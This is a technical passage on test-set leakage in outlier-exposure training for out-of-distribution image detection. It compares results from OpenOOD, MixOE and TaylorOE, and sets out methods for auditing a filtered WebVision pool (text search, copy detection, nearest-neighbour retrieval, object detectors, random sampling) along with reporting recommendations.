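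The pools differ much more on unfamiliar classes from CIFAR itself. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on six CIFAR-10 classes and tested it on the other four. AUROC was 92.5% without a pool, 96.3% with the 300K images and 90.4% with YFCC-15M. CIFAR and the 300K images both come from Tiny Images, but that alone can't explain the gain, since the six known classes come from there as well as the four unknown ones. Either the classifier learns something useful about small object pictures in general from the 300K images, or the cleaning missed some pictures of the held-out classes.

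To measure resemblance directly, Wang and colleagues represented each picture by a network's internal features, scaled to unit length. They took each test outlier's distance to its nearest neighbours in the pool and averaged over all test outliers:

$$\text{Dist}=\frac{1}{n\,K'}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{K'} d\!\left(z_i^{\text{test}},\,z_{j}^{\text{pool}}\right)$$

Here n is the number of test outliers, K′ is the number of neighbours and z is a picture's features. A second measure, maximum mean discrepancy, compares the two sets as wholes. By both measures, OE detected outliers better the closer they were to the pool.

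This correlation has several possible causes. Two pictures can have similar features because they show the same kind of object, because they come from the same website, or because the network represents both as equally unlike a frog or a truck. Wang and colleagues also looked up the nearest neighbours of individual test pictures, and on the small benchmarks these came from the pool. But they used networks trained by OE, which trains a network to treat all pool images alike. If the network treats a test outlier the same way, the outlier's features will tend to be close to those of pool images, so this evidence is partly circular.

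### The same method at ImageNet scale

OE mostly made detection worse with ordinary-sized photographs and a larger network. Wang and colleagues compared a network trained without outliers to two trained with OE, one using Places scenes as outliers and the other using YFCC-15M. The unknown classes are divided into an easy group and a hard group based on how closely they resemble the known classes.

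| Known and unknown classes from | No pool | OE, Places | OE, YFCC-15M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 80.3 / 75.1 | 82.4 / 75.6 | 79.4 / 72.6 |
| CUB (birds) | 88.3 / 79.3 | 79.2 / 73.8 | 75.2 / 70.3 |
| Stanford Cars | 94.0 / 82.2 | 91.0 / 78.7 | 84.0 / 71.3 |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 90.7 / 82.6 | 88.4 / 79.2 | 74.2 / 66.6 |

*AUROC in per cent, easy / hard unknown classes.*

Wang and colleagues explain this by the distance between the pool and the test outliers. On these larger benchmarks, the nearest neighbours of a test picture were often not in the pool, and they think it is hard to find a pool that covers the range of possible outliers. The finding agrees with the MixOE results, in which plain OE lowered fine-grained detection for all four kinds of object.

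However, distance alone does not explain the size of the losses. If the pool has no pictures near an unknown aircraft, w in the mixture formula stays close to 1, and the detector should do about as well as before. Instead, the score fell from 90.7% to 74.2%, so training on the pool made detection worse. YFCC-15M may include photographs of the known aircraft, which OE would teach the network to be unsure about. Fine-tuning on a very mixed collection may also have made the network less sensitive to the small visual differences between aircraft.

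### When the pool and a test set share a source

The first version of OpenOOD allowed training and test outliers to share categories. In the formula, this corresponds to a large e, so the ideal prediction on those test outliers would be almost flat. Comparing scores between this version and version 1.5 would not isolate how much the overlap raised them, because version 1.5 also changed other things, such as the tuning data and the number of training runs.

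Version 1.5 removed the shared categories, but TIN-597, the pool for the CIFAR classifiers, still comes from the same source as Tiny ImageNet. For a CIFAR-100 classifier, the near-OOD test sets are Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Plain OE averages 88.3% on the two, the best near-OOD result on that benchmark, compared with 80.3% for MSP. Zhang and colleagues attribute OE's lead to the similarity between the pool and Tiny ImageNet.

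If they are right, the score on Tiny ImageNet should be far above the score on CIFAR-10. The paper prints only the average and puts the separate scores in an online table, but the average limits what those scores can be. If OE left the CIFAR-10 score at about 80%, the Tiny ImageNet score would have to be about 97%. If OE raised the CIFAR-10 score to 85%, the Tiny ImageNet score would be about 92%. The first case seems more likely, because in 2018 OE barely helped a CIFAR-100 classifier detect CIFAR-10, even with a much larger outlier pool.

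Other results in the same benchmark fit this explanation. The OE-trained CIFAR-100 classifier scores 81.4% on far-OOD sets, which look quite different from TIN-597. Several methods that use no outliers do better, including one that compares a picture's features with those of its nearest ID training images (82.4%). OE's near-OOD gain over MSP also shrinks from 8.0 points on CIFAR-100 to 1.5 on ImageNet-200. The ID images in ImageNet-200 come from ImageNet too, so looking like an ImageNet picture no longer separates outliers from known classes. The two tasks also differ in image size and difficulty, so the shared source may account for only part of the change.

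A similar outlier pool does not guarantee a high score, though. MixOE trained on the same TIN-597 images but reached only 81.0% on near outliers for CIFAR-100, hardly better than MSP. Every picture MixOE trains on is part CIFAR, and this blending may weaken whatever sign of a common source plain OE picks up.

### Pools that look nothing like the test

The best evidence that OE can work without much overlap is from 2018, when Hendrycks and colleagues trained a classifier on house numbers (the SVHN dataset) and used 80 Million Tiny Images as the outlier pool. With outliers as the positive class, FPR95 fell from 11.4% to 0.3% when they tested on icons such as emojis, and from 6.4% to 0.1% on letters of the alphabet. On handwritten digits, AUPR rose from 94.2% to 97.0%. They take these results to mean that the pool need not be close to the test outliers.

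Digits are an easy case, however. Plain MSP already rejected most of these outliers, and a network that learns to assign high confidence only to digits will reject nearly everything else. The pool may also have been closer to the test images than it sounds. It was collected by searching the web for tens of thousands of nouns, so it probably contains clip art, logos and signs with letters, and the researchers had removed only the CIFAR pictures.

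Their text experiments provide a cleaner comparison. For a classifier of film reviews, they replaced a pool of Wikipedia sentences with one from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly old books. Average AUROC was 90.1% with the books and 89.3% with Wikipedia, although the two pools have very different statistics. If closeness to the test outliers were decisive, changing the pool this much should have had a larger effect, unless both pools happened to be equally close.

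Closeness to the ID data seemed to matter more. When Hendrycks and colleagues edited the outlier text to look more like the ID text, detection improved significantly. Without these edits, the network could tell the two apart by superficial cues and learned little else. Weighting difficult outliers more heavily helped with the hardest test cases but made detection of plain noise slightly worse. These findings suggest that outliers close to the ID data help even when they are chosen without knowledge of the test data, and MixOE relies on the same idea.

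### Known classes left in the pool

The same formula covers known species left in the pool, which lower the score instead of raising it. If a share c of the pool consists of ID images, then p_aux = (1 − c)q + c·p_in. For a typical known bird, q is close to zero, so

$$w\approx\frac{1}{1+\lambda c}$$

With λ = 1, a share of 1% lowers w only to 0.99, and a share of 50% lowers it to 0.67. Leaked test outliers had a much larger effect in the earlier example, where a 1% leak lowered w to 0.66. Many identical or similar ID images with the correct label counteract an ID image in the pool, but there may be almost nothing to counteract a leaked test outlier.

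Across experiments, a few ID images do limited damage, though the amount varies. In *Taylor Outlier Exposure*, Fukuda and Aizawa (2024) mixed ID images into the 300K random images and measured average FPR95 over six sets of test outliers.

| ID images in the pool | CIFAR-10 classifier | CIFAR-100 classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.3 | 50.1 |
| 10% | 4.6 | 50.5 |
| 25% | 5.2 | 52.5 |
| 50% | 6.6 | 57.8 |
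| 90% | 16.8 | 78.0 |
| 95% | 28.1 | 82.3 |
| No outlier training | 33.4 | 74.7 |

For CIFAR-10, even an outlier pool with 95% ID images was better than no outlier training. For CIFAR-100, OE became worse than no outlier training at some point between 50% and 90% ID images.

Lei and colleagues used CIFAR-100 as the outlier pool for a CIFAR-10 classifier and found more harm at low levels of overlap. With 10% ID images in the pool, the share of missed outliers rose by more than 7 points, compared with 0.3 points in the other study. Classification accuracy fell from 92.2% to 90.9%, and to 88.0% when half the pool was ID images. The results probably differ because CIFAR-100 is less varied than the 300K images and closer to CIFAR-10, which leaves the network fewer clear outliers to learn from.

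By the rough estimate in the previous section, mislabelled WebVision pictures would make birds of any species about 0.8% of the bird classifier's training outliers. Even if all these birds were known species, scaling down the results of Lei and colleagues would give a loss of less than one point. Known species in the pool could therefore hide a small leakage gain in OE's fine-grained score, but probably not a large one. This assumes that the effect is the same for birds as for CIFAR pictures, which is uncertain because neighbouring bird species are much more alike than CIFAR classes.

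Fukuda and Aizawa's remedy, TaylorOE, may affect both kinds of leftover. They observe that ID images produce the largest OE losses, because the network starts out confident about them and OE trains it to make flat predictions. These images therefore strongly affect the weights. TaylorOE replaces −log p in the loss with the first terms of its Taylor series around p = 1. The new loss stays close to the old one for moderate probabilities but levels off when p is near zero, so images with very confident predictions have little influence. With 95% ID images in the CIFAR-10 pool, TaylorOE reduced FPR95 from 28.1% to 11.4%.

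An unknown bird that the network mistakes for a known species also gets a confident prediction, so TaylorOE would probably reduce its influence on training too. Leaked images would then inflate the test scores less, but the method would also learn less from legitimate outliers that resemble ID images. Fukuda and Aizawa saw something similar when they combined TaylorOE with a technique that creates difficult outliers. The combination did not consistently beat TaylorOE alone.

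### Leakage or legitimate coverage

If OE works best on outliers that lie near the pool, one could call its scores inflated, and Wang and colleagues come close to this view. OE scores higher on a benchmark whose test outliers happen to resemble the pool, but users can't count on that match, and OE's losses at ImageNet scale show what happens without it. Zhang and colleagues similarly found in OpenOOD v1.5 that outlier training helps mainly when training and test outliers are alike.

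The argument for calling it coverage is that any trained detector generalises from the examples it has seen, and OE's varied pool is meant to include something close to most of the pictures a user may encounter. Zhang and colleagues explain OE's success with coarse-grained outliers in this way. If the filter worked, no information about the test set contributed to that result, and a user with the same pool would get the same benefit.

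Distances in feature space can't distinguish coverage from leakage. In the mixture formula, coverage contributes (1 − e)q to the density of the pool and leakage contributes et, but the classifier and the distances both depend only on the sum. To tell the two apart, one has to know where the nearby pool images came from and whether they would still be nearby if the researchers had picked other test outliers.

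The pool's closeness to Tiny ImageNet in OpenOOD v1.5 is at least partly a measurement problem, even though the two share no category. A user's unknown pictures won't come from ImageNet, so whatever the detector gains from the common source will disappear in use. The rejection of emojis by a digit classifier looks more like a result of broad coverage, since nobody would choose a general collection of web pictures with emojis in mind. The coarse-grained results on filtered WebVision could be either. The pool is general and the filter removed the obvious overlap, but the pool and some of the test sets still draw on the same websites, and no one can tell from the score how many cars the filter missed.

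Coverage can also turn into leakage through the choice of outlier pool. Wang and colleagues suggest that their findings could guide researchers in selecting outlier data. But someone who picks the pool closest to a benchmark's test outliers has used those outliers to design the training, even if the pool and the test set share no pictures or categories. The same choice is sensible for a user who knows which outliers to expect, such as a bird survey whose cameras also photograph squirrels. The survey's test score would then measure how well the detector rejects squirrels, and the survey would need other pictures to test the detector on outliers the user did not expect.

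## Checking a filtered pool for remaining leakage

Finding the cars that a category filter missed requires searching the pool itself. The MixOE pool has 1,948,000 images left, so it makes sense to start with quick automatic searches of every image, then have people check a small part of the pool more carefully. For a bird classifier, each search has to cover cars, butterflies and aircraft as well as birds.

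The 491,000 removed images, most of which presumably show one of the four concepts, can help test the search tools. An auditor can pick out a few hundred that clearly do, run a tool on them and count how many it finds. The result will be somewhat optimistic, because the bird is usually the main subject in these pictures, while many of those still in the pool will have it in the background.

### Searching titles, descriptions and tags

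The easiest check is to search the text that Li and colleagues saved with WebVision's images. The search terms should include every name below the four concepts in WordNet, plus the test datasets' class names, most of which are not in WordNet (for example, "Ford F-150"). Latin names are also worth adding because some descriptions use them.

A text search finds pictures whose owners or websites named a bird in them, even if WebVision filed them under "lakeside". It also produces false alarms, because "jaguar" can mean a cat or a car and "beetle" usually means the insect rather than the car. It misses untitled pictures, names in other languages and objects the owner didn't mention. The removed images don't give a fair estimate of how often the search misses, because search engines found many of them through the same words.

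Some Flickr images also come with location and camera data, which could link a pool photograph to a test photograph from the same outing, but only if the test set has such data too. *MMATR-X* (2026), a study of pretraining on satellite and radar images, could not always check for overlap in place or time because many benchmarks publish no coordinates or timestamps.

### Finding copies of test pictures

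Copy detection compares every test image with every pool image. A perceptual hash reduces a picture to a short code that barely changes when someone resizes or recompresses the file. A learned descriptor serves the same purpose, but it is a longer list of numbers produced by a neural network.

Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, measured how often image-matching tools recognise altered copies among about 99,000 product photographs. They set each tool's threshold to allow one false match in ten million comparisons. The best descriptor, which had won a 2021 copy-detection contest, found 75.5% of the altered copies. The widely used descriptor SSCD found 71.2%, the general-purpose encoder DINOv2-B found 65.0%, and the hash PDQ found 49.5%.

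Most reposted pictures are probably easier to find than these figures suggest, because every tool handled compression, resizing and colour changes almost perfectly. The hashes failed when the geometry changed. After a crop to 70% of each side, PDQ never ranked the original first, while SSCD ranked it first for 98% of the pictures. For pictures pasted at half size onto another photograph, the best tool found 58% and the hashes found none.

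The threshold also determines how many matches people have to check. Comparing the 2,149 held-out bird images with the whole pool takes 4.2 billion comparisons, so a false-match rate of one in ten million gives about 420 false matches, which a person can look through in an hour or so. A threshold with a tenth of that rate would leave about 42, and in the benchmark it lowered SSCD's detection rate by only 1.5 percentage points. The false-match rate may be different for bird photographs, since most false matches in the benchmark came from near-identical products.

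The similarity threshold needs to be checked on the pool itself. *MONET* (2026), which describes a large image collection, took SSCD's recommended threshold of 0.75 and examined random pairs from each narrow band of similarity. Pairs above 0.75 were consistently near-duplicates, while those below it only showed related things. *FineVision* (2025) used SSCD to compare a training collection with 66 test sets. It did not treat a match as proof of contamination and left the flagged images in the release, but it published the software and the test sets' descriptors so that others could repeat the search.

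A copy search does not detect other photographs of the same species or pictures from the same source. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) compared pathology training sets with four benchmarks and found more overlap in the institutions that supplied the slides than in the individual cases, even where removing duplicate cases seemed to have worked. For web photographs, the equivalent check would compare photographers and websites, where the records include them.

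### Retrieving the nearest neighbours of test images

A general image encoder such as CLIP or DINOv2 can find different photographs of the same kind of object because it tends to give pictures of similar things similar vectors. The auditor retrieves perhaps the ten closest pool images for each test image and looks at them.

Looking at the ranking is better than relying on a strict cut-off. With CLIP as the encoder, the threshold that Ramos and colleagues set for identical images found every unaltered copy but only 8% of the altered ones. Yet when images had been cropped, mirrored or resized, CLIP often ranked the original first with a score below the threshold.

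Different encoders also find different duplicates. In *CleanPatrick* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2025), crowd workers judged possible duplicate pairs that an encoder called DINO had proposed from a dermatology collection. When the researchers later tried other ways of proposing pairs, a network trained on ImageNet labels led them to 17 more duplicates, while a sample of pairs proposed by two pixel-based methods contained none. Using two encoders is therefore safer than using one, and neither should be the classifier under test, because OE has trained it to treat all pool images alike.

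This step is weak at detecting background objects because each vector represents the whole image. The vector for a photo of a lake with a distant heron will probably be closer to those of other lake photos than to those of heron photos. Splitting each pool image into tiles and encoding them separately would help, but it would take several times as much compute.

### Running an object detector

An object detector can find background objects by drawing a box around each object it recognises. Open-vocabulary detectors accept any word as a query, so the audit doesn't require training a new one. The query should be a broad word such as "bird", because *Fine-Grained Open-Vocabulary Object Detection with Fined-Grained Prompts* (2025) reports that these detectors often don't recognise very specific class names.

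False alarms are common and depend on details of the set-up. *LexiDet-OVD* (2026) asked the detector OWL-ViT only for kinds of object absent from the picture. In 176 of 2,799 cases (6%), the answer changed with the wording of the query, so at least one wording produced a false alarm. At that rate, searching the pool for birds alone would produce more than 120,000 false alarms. *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* (2026) tested detectors on 4,400 forest pictures without people in them. At a common threshold, the detector GLIP reported about 21 people per picture, though results varied greatly between detectors.

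A detector mislabels more objects when its list of queries is short. In *The Cost of Omission*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave the detector Grounding DINO-L eight class names, and it reported 52% of the objects outside those classes as one of the eight. When the researchers added the names of other things that were probably in the picture and ignored any answers with those names, the rate fell to 10%.

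An audit can use the same technique without extra work, because WebVision already has a likely name for something in each picture. An auditor looking for cars in the parking meter images should also query "parking meter". Names closely related to the query should be left out, because they can lower the score of a real object. *The Cost of Omission* excludes such names, and would not add "aircraft carrier" to a search for "aircraft".

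Newer detectors are better suited to checking whether a picture contains a bird at all. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that estimates the probability that the requested concept appears anywhere in the picture, then multiplies each box's score by that probability. Its training also included plausible but wrong phrases. But a low probability hides every box. *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* (2026) found this with camouflaged objects that another part of the model had located correctly. Many butterflies and ground-nesting birds are camouflaged, so the auditor should set a low threshold and expect more false alarms.

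### Looking at the pictures

People have to confirm what the tools flag and also look at pictures that no tool flagged. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021) had to do both when they rebuilt a CIFAR-10 test for *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They first sorted whole Tiny ImageNet categories by meaning, but unrelated categories still contained pictures of CIFAR-10 classes, and they had to filter some of these by hand.

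The highest-ranked matches show the worst cases but not how common they are. Only a random sample can give an estimate for the whole pool. If a share p of the pool shows a test concept, the chance of seeing none in n random images is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

| Random images checked, no hits | Upper bound on share | Images in the pool | In a 74,000-image draw |
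|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 19,500 | 740 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 5,800 | 220 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,950 | 74 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 195 | 7 |

A clean sample of 300 excludes very little, since its upper bound is only slightly below the rough estimate of about 21,000 test-related pictures from wrong labels. A clean sample of 3,000 would show that estimate to be far too high. If the auditor finds three hits in 300, the 95% interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%, or 4,000 to 56,000 images in the pool.

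The bound assumes that people notice every bird. If they overlook one in five, a clean sample of 300 allows leakage of up to 1.25%, or about 24,000 images. They also need a rule, fixed in advance, for whether to count a car mirror, a painted butterfly or a speck that may be an aeroplane. Separate counts for main subjects and background objects would be more useful than one total, since the two probably affect training differently.

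Combining the detector with random samples makes better use of people's time. Suppose the detector flags 100,000 images, and 50 of a random 500 turn out to be real leakage. That suggests about 10,000 real cases among the flagged images. If 3,000 random unflagged images contain none, at most about 1,850 more remain in the rest of the pool.

Researchers could also avoid most of the estimating by looking at every pool image that a training run will use. A MixOE run for birds uses at most about 74,000, which they could draw before training and save as a list. Checking one image per second would take about 20 hours, a modest amount of work for a benchmark that others will reuse. Plain OE uses twice as many outliers, so checking them would take about 40 hours.

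### Measuring the effect on the score

An audit measures how much leakage remains, and further training runs can show how much it affects the score. The simplest comparison is between runs that use the filtered pool and runs that use all of WebVision, with the same number of outliers in each. The MixOE study by Zhang and colleagues does not include this comparison. However, the full collection also contains more kinds of picture, and that variety could raise the score without any leakage.

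A third run can separate the two effects by using a pool reduced by 491,000 images, all from randomly chosen categories unrelated to the test. Removing individual images at random would be a poor control, since all thousand concepts would remain. If the filtered pool gives a lower coarse-grained score than the randomly reduced one, the removed images of cars, butterflies and aircraft were probably raising the score. The researchers need to repeat the run with several random selections of categories, because removing all the dogs may affect the score more than removing all the furniture.

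*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) used this kind of control. It retrained the model after removing the training images most similar to a test set, the least similar images, or a random selection. Removing the most similar images lowered performance more than either alternative. Such a drop is better read as an upper limit on the effect of leakage, because some of the similar images were legitimate examples that any user would also have had.

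The most informative experiment adds known amounts of leakage. In a draw of 74,000 outliers, researchers could replace 0%, 0.1%, 1% and 10% of the images (0, 74, 740 and 7,400) with pictures of cars, butterflies and aircraft. These pictures should come from the training splits of the test datasets, so that no test image is among them. A second series would add photographs of the held-out bird species, and a third would add copies of test images. Plotting the score against the amount added then shows how much a leak of the size estimated by the audit would raise the score. If 0.1% raises TNR95 by half a point and the audit puts the leak below 0.1%, the published score is unlikely to be more than about half a point too high.

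This reading fails if the first few car pictures produce most of the effect. The curve would then look flat because the starting pool already contained enough cars to raise the score. The experiment should therefore start from a sample that people have checked in full.

Small effects will be hard to detect. With 2,149 test images and a TNR95 near 22%, the standard error is about 0.9 percentage points. For aircraft, with 333 held-out images, it is about 2.2 points. Using the same test images in every run removes some of this noise, but researchers would still need several training runs for each amount tested.

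Copies should have their own series because a network can memorise them. Ramos and colleagues looked at the 778 ImageNet validation images whose identical training copy has a different label. A standard network classified only 29.2% of them correctly, compared with 83.3% of a random sample. The network had probably learned the copy's label, though some of these images may be ambiguous. Training on a copy of a test outlier in the pool could also lower a network's confidence on that exact image, but less strongly, because a short OE run uses most pool images only once.

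When the leak consists only of copies of test images, deleting them from the test set and rescoring the model gives a first estimate of their effect without retraining. *MMATR-X* found 160 images that appeared in both its pretraining data and a test set, and deleting them from the test set lowered the score by 0.1 points. Ramos and colleagues recommend removing leaked images from the training data where possible, and from the test set otherwise.

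### A leakage fingerprint for a different fault

In July 2026, Balachandran proposed a quick test for leakage in OOD benchmarks that doesn't require retraining the network. It arose from work on the document benchmark that treated memos as OOD although the model had trained on them. The test uses the network's internal features to check whether a simple linear classifier, trained with labels, can separate the supposed outliers from the ID images, and whether an ordinary detector, fitted only to ID training images, can do so as well.

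The test raises an alarm if the linear classifier's AUROC is at least 95% and the better of two ordinary detectors stays below 65%. A class from the training data produces this combination because the network has learned to distinguish it, but the detectors' examples of normal data include its images. For the memos, the linear classifier reached 100% and the better detector 63.4%.

Balachandran tested the rule on 52 settings built from four networks. It caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean settings. Both missed leaks involved the cat class of CIFAR-10. When Balachandran removed the leaked class from the detector's fitting data but left the network unchanged, the scores for all 20 alarms and near-alarms became clearly normal. Comparing scores before and after this removal is therefore more reliable than using the fixed thresholds, which only just catch the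 original case. The memo leak set off the alarm in two of five runs in the network's ordinary features, and it was obvious only in the features of the detector that first exposed it.

Balachandran then applied the test to 24 standard pairs of ID and OOD datasets. The test raised one alarm, for a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the outliers. Balachandran attributes the alarm to the difficulty of the pair, since the fitting data contained no CIFAR-10 images and a second network did not trigger an alarm on the same datasets.

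This result doesn't show that any outlier pool is free of leakage. The fingerprint test checks for a trained class inside the set of normal examples, which makes detection scores collapse. Test outliers in an OE pool raise scores instead, because they teach the network to treat those images as unusual. A bird classifier trained on hundreds of leaked cars would detect cars very well, and the test would not reveal the leak.

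### Taking training outliers from the opposite group

Researchers can also design a benchmark so that large overlaps are unlikely. Lunardi and colleagues do this in their time-series benchmark by training on far outliers when they test on near ones, and vice versa.

Under this rule, training outliers helped the paper's own method, HyperTF, only a little. On a collection of single-channel signals, the share of near outliers it missed fell from 12.9% to 12.6%, and the share of far outliers from 2.1% to 1.9%. On multi-channel signals, the share of near outliers missed fell from 6.1% to 4.9%, but the share of far outliers rose from 3.3% to 4.2%. Adding MixOE lowered the latter to 3.0%. On near outliers, plain OE did worse than plain MSP, which uses no outlier training. OE missed 72.6% on single-channel signals, compared with 67.0% for MSP, and 76.1% on multi-channel signals, compared with 62.5%.

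These modest results don't prove that leakage explains OE's larger gains elsewhere. Sensor signals differ from photographs, and the two pools are also unequal. The near group is smaller than the far group and covers fewer types of signal, so the far tests rely on a weaker pool. A fair comparison would cut both pools to the same size.

For birds, the MixOE filter already aims to remove all birds from the pool used for the test on unknown species. The complementary test would use only birds from outside the ID and held-out species as outliers in training, then test on cars, butterflies and aircraft. WebVision has plenty of bird categories for this, but a car image mislabelled "brambling" would still get in, so the pool would need the same audit.

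### Cleaner test sets

Some recent work cleans the test outliers instead of the pool. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of the usual OOD test sets for ImageNet classifiers. Among the clear cases, they found objects from the ID classes in 59.5% of images from a Places subset, 57.0% from a set of species photographs, and only 4.9% from OpenImage-O. A detector that correctly recognises a known object in such an image is marked wrong. They therefore built NINCO, a set of 5,879 images in 64 classes, and checked every image themselves. They concluded that a test set cannot be made both clean and difficult without manual checks.

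In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) re-examined 2,597 ImageNet validation images that an earlier review could not assign to any of the thousand classes. Two people judged each image using a language model's description, a reverse image search and pictures of similar classes, and a third joined them to settle disagreements. They accepted 655 images as outliers, found a known class in 962 and could not decide on 980. Even among the 474 images that the earlier reviewers had declared free of ImageNet classes, 197 contained one. Every combination of classifier and detector in the study missed at least 51% of the 655 outliers, and for one strong classifier the lowest miss rate was 3.8 times as high as on NINCO.

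NINCO and Fi-ImageNet-1k remove ID objects from the test outliers, but this does nothing about test outliers in the training data. Both sets need a fresh audit before anyone uses them with WebVision. Eight of NINCO's classes came from websites such as Flickr, which is also WebVision's largest source. Fi-ImageNet-1k consists of images that were filed under ImageNet's thousand concepts but don't belong there, and WebVision's searches for the same concepts may have returned some of the same images.

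### What to publish with a filtered pool

Other researchers can check a filtered pool only if they can rebuild it. A paper that trains on one should publish the following with its code:

1. The WordNet IDs of all removed categories, the WordNet version, the synsets at which the filter started and the decisions on borderline categories such as car wheels.
2. A hash of every image in the pool, with marks for those used in training. Kazempourradi and colleagues identify every file in their benchmark by a cryptographic hash, which shows whether two groups have the same files without anyone having to redistribute the pictures. Perceptual hashes or copy-detection descriptors would also let others search for altered copies.
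3. The exact initial weights, the data they were trained on and any known overlap between that data and the test outliers.
4. The images used for tuning, the settings tried and the division of the classes on which the researchers chose them.
5. The audit results for each tool, including search terms, model versions, thresholds and the numbers of images flagged, checked and confirmed. For the random sample, the paper should give its size, the number of hits and the upper bound, and for any controlled runs the score at each level of added leakage.
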